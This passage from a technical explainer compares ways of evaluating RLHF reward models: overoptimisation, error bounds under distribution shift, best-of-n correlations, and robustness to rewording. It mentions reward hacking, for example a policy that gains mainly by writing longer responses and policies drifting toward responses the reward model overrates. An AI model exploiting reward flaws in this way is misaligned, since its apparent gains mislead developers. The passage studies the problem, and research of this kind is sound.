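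Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements of this effect in 2022. They optimised policies against a learned reward model, scored the results with a stronger one, and tracked how the difference between the two models' scores grew.

One remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues did this in their toy problem by giving more weight to the labelled responses that the current policy was more likely to produce. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, whereas ordinary training stalled. Reweighting can't help with a type of response that is missing from the labelled data.

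### A bound on the error in use

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how large the average error can become:

average error in use ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution).

C measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the training data. It is calculated by dividing each response's probability under the new distribution by its probability under the training distribution, squaring the ratio, averaging over the training distribution and taking the square root. If the two distributions are the same, C is 1.

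In the example, the mean squared error on the initial responses is 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016, with a square root of 0.126. When type B's share rises from 10% to 80%, its ratio is 8 and type A's is 0.22, so C = √(0.1 × 8² + 0.9 × 0.22²) = 2.54. The bound is 2.54 × 0.126 = 0.321, barely above the actual error of 0.32.

The bound is less useful when the overrated responses are rare. If only 1 in 10,000 initial responses were type B, a sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none. The measured error would then be zero, although optimisation could still make type B common. If the training distribution could never produce some of the policy's responses, the bound wouldn't apply.

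Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for new prompts and a factor for new responses. If these are 1.5 and 2, C can't exceed 3. A developer can reduce the prompt factor by collecting labels on the new prompts, and the response factor by labelling the current policy's responses.

Neither training objective has an advantage in the bound, because the objective affects it only through the training error and the resulting policy. That error includes any prompt offset, which can't be measured from preference labels, so a developer who has only comparisons can't calculate the bound.

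### Accuracy and best-of-n

The strongest evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness comes from best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick one response per prompt. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks.

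The factuality domain had the highest correlation with the overall results, and the mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and coding particularly well. Focus and Ties had weaker correlations, probably because none of the seven tests directly measured those skills. The reward models covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than among a few leading models.

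In *RMB*, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with five responses per prompt, which came either from one language model or from five different ones. The reward models' ranking on RMB correlated positively with how well the responses they picked did on three other benchmarks of helpfulness and one of safety, while their ranking on the original RewardBench correlated poorly. RMB's best-of-n lists generally predicted the results better than its pairs did. The leaderboard lists only eight conventional reward models, so these correlations are imprecise.

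*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) compares several measures using the 32 answers to each question in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* and scores from 14 reward models, including a simple length baseline. Across five benchmarks, the median Kendall's τ between pair accuracy and low regret (little lost by picking the top-scoring answer) was 0.86, which means the two measures ranked about 93% of pairs of reward models in the same order. The correlation between scores and correctness across all answers agreed less with low regret, with a τ of 0.64, or about 82% of pairs.

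A measure can rank reward models well even if many of them are poor. In 30 of the 70 combinations of model and benchmark, choosing by score did worse than always taking the answer in one fixed position, such as the seventh. The positions carry no information, so this rule is random choice, helped by picking the best position afterwards. Pair accuracy and regret were also measured on the same benchmark each time, so the test doesn't show whether accuracy on one dataset predicts regret on another.

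### Good overall agreement, poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) explains in detail why the overall correlation performs worse. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference labels. The correlation across all responses was 0.47, but choosing the top-scoring response to each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

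The overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels combines between-prompt agreement, on which prompts have good responses on average, and within-prompt agreement, on which responses to the same prompt are better. Best-of-n depends only on within-prompt agreement.

The between-prompt part dominated here. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, leaving 26% and 19% within prompts. The overall correlation is a weighted sum:

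overall r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt r + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt r.

The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, which implies a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53. The between-prompt term is then 0.41 and the within-prompt term is 0.06. With no within-prompt agreement, the overall correlation would still have been 0.41, but GPT-5's choices would have been little better than random.

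Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs were tied. Its accuracy was 67.6% on pairs where neither the scores nor the labels were tied, but only 55.2% when each tie counted as half correct. Pair accuracy that includes ties in this way would have shown the weakness, which the overall correlation did not show.

However, easy pairs can also inflate pair accuracy. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's accuracy on untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2% and the overall correlation rose to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four responses. A developer should therefore test a reward model on responses as similar in quality as those it will choose between.

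For five other judges, rescaling the scores to fit the labels without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the choices almost unchanged. The best of those judges, GPT-5.2, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 18.6%.

Showing the judge both responses together removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, with ties again counting one half. But when GPT-5 chose among four responses by comparing every pair, it achieved 68.6% of the possible improvement, compared with 79.8% when it scored each response separately. GPT-4.1 mini also did better with separate scores. These tests used only 40 and 100 prompts, but they show that a gain in pair accuracy may not carry over to choosing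 among more responses.

Landesberg tested prompted judges, so the effects may differ in size for trained reward models. But the formula applies to any scorer, and Bradley–Terry training lets a model shift all its scores for a prompt by an arbitrary constant. These shifts could change the model's overall correlation without affecting which responses it prefers.

### Accuracy and policy training

Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models and measured the resulting policies' average score on nine tasks. The initial model scored 54.1 on these tasks. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores produced weaker policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO on the same preference data, which scored 60.3 on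 the nine tasks.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built on a Llama Instruct model instead of a Tulu one, barely improved the policy. Reward models trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning, also produced worse policies. Benchmark scores had predicted best-of-n results well across many kinds of reward model, but in those tests the responses always came from the initial policy. One possible explanation is that a mismatched reward model judges the initial responses well but becomes unreliable as the policy changes, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

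*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a developer's own training. RewardBench scores broadly matched the quality of the reward models, but a higher-scoring model didn't always produce a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved mainly by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. A benchmark would not detect this flaw if its pairs rarely set a long, weak answer against a short, strong one.

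Accuracy may also fail to predict which reward model will work better when their accuracies are similar. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with reward models that write out their reasons. The reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, and its correlation with the policies' performance was 0.366. When a judgment also needed sound reasons to count as correct, the correlation was 0.947. The narrow range explains part of the weak result, since a little noise can reorder models that differ by 3 points. A reward model that picks the right response for a bad reason may also fail on new responses where that reason favours the worse one.

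Pair accuracy is also limited because it counts every mistake equally. Misranking two responses that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training, but overrating a response that the policy can easily learn to produce may ruin the training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking mistakes by how much they are expected to harm training. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

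### Confidence under small changes

A reward model can become less reliable while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose rewording a pair of responses reduces the difference between their scores from 3 to 1. The preferred response still scores higher, so the pair is still ranked correctly, but the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer that response falls from 95% to 73%.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this fall in confidence to measure robustness. They calculate the probability for each pair before and after a change to the text, then divide the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls. They call the result the suitability risk. If confidence falls by 0.05 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10, the suitability risk is 0.5. To check that the fall isn't due to chance, they randomly reverse the signs of the individual differences many times and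 count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

They applied ten such changes to chat pairs from RM-Bench and tested 26 reward models and judges. Translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of them, while random typing errors in the prompts did so for only 11.

Zang and colleagues then tested whether suitability risk predicts how trained policies perform. They picked ten of the reward models and trained two policies with each, starting from the same Llama 3 8B model. The first policy trained on ordinary prompts, and the second on altered prompts with instructions to write responses in the altered styles. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. The higher a reward model's suitability risk, the smaller the share of comparisons the second policy tended to win (rank correlation −0.881). The change in the reward model's accuracy had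 a correlation of only −0.261 with that share (p = 0.47).

The correlation is unexpectedly negative, meaning reward models that kept more of their accuracy tended to produce slightly worse results. But with ten models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.77 to 0.44, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. Each win rate also has a standard error of about 5 points.

The comparison also favours the suitability risk. Zang and colleagues picked five models with low risk and five with high risk, and leaving out the middle of a range tends to strengthen a correlation. They didn't choose models by their change in accuracy in the same way. The outcome measure is also narrow, because it compares two policies trained with the same reward model. A reward model that produced equally bad policies in both settings would have a win rate of about 50% and look robust.

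### Which measure fits which use

| Use | Most relevant measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among responses to one prompt | pair accuracy, or the share of the possible improvement achieved | easy pairs and uncounted ties |
| Selecting across prompts | average rating of the responses kept from a pool of prompts | ratings that aren't comparable between prompts |
| Training a policy | quality of the policy after a trial run, judged independently of the reward model | a different starting model or set of prompts |

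For best-of-n, the test should use responses from the policy that will generate the candidates, with the same number per prompt. On Landesberg's data, a reward model choosing among four responses would need a pair accuracy of about 60% to achieve half of the possible improvement, and about 69% to achieve three quarters. These thresholds depend on how much the responses differ in quality, so they won't hold for every dataset.

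When a developer selects across prompts, the reward model also needs to get differences between prompts right, so an overall correlation is more relevant than it is for best-of-n. Pair accuracy can even be higher for the worse model, as happened with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's omitted-mean models on familiar data.

For policy training, pair accuracy is most useful for ruling out weak reward models before a trial run. During the trial run, a developer can sample pairs from the partly trained policy, have people label them, and measure the reward model's accuracy again. If accuracy is much lower than on the initial policy's pairs, the policy has moved to responses that the reward model can't judge reliably, and the developer can use the new labels to retrain the reward model.
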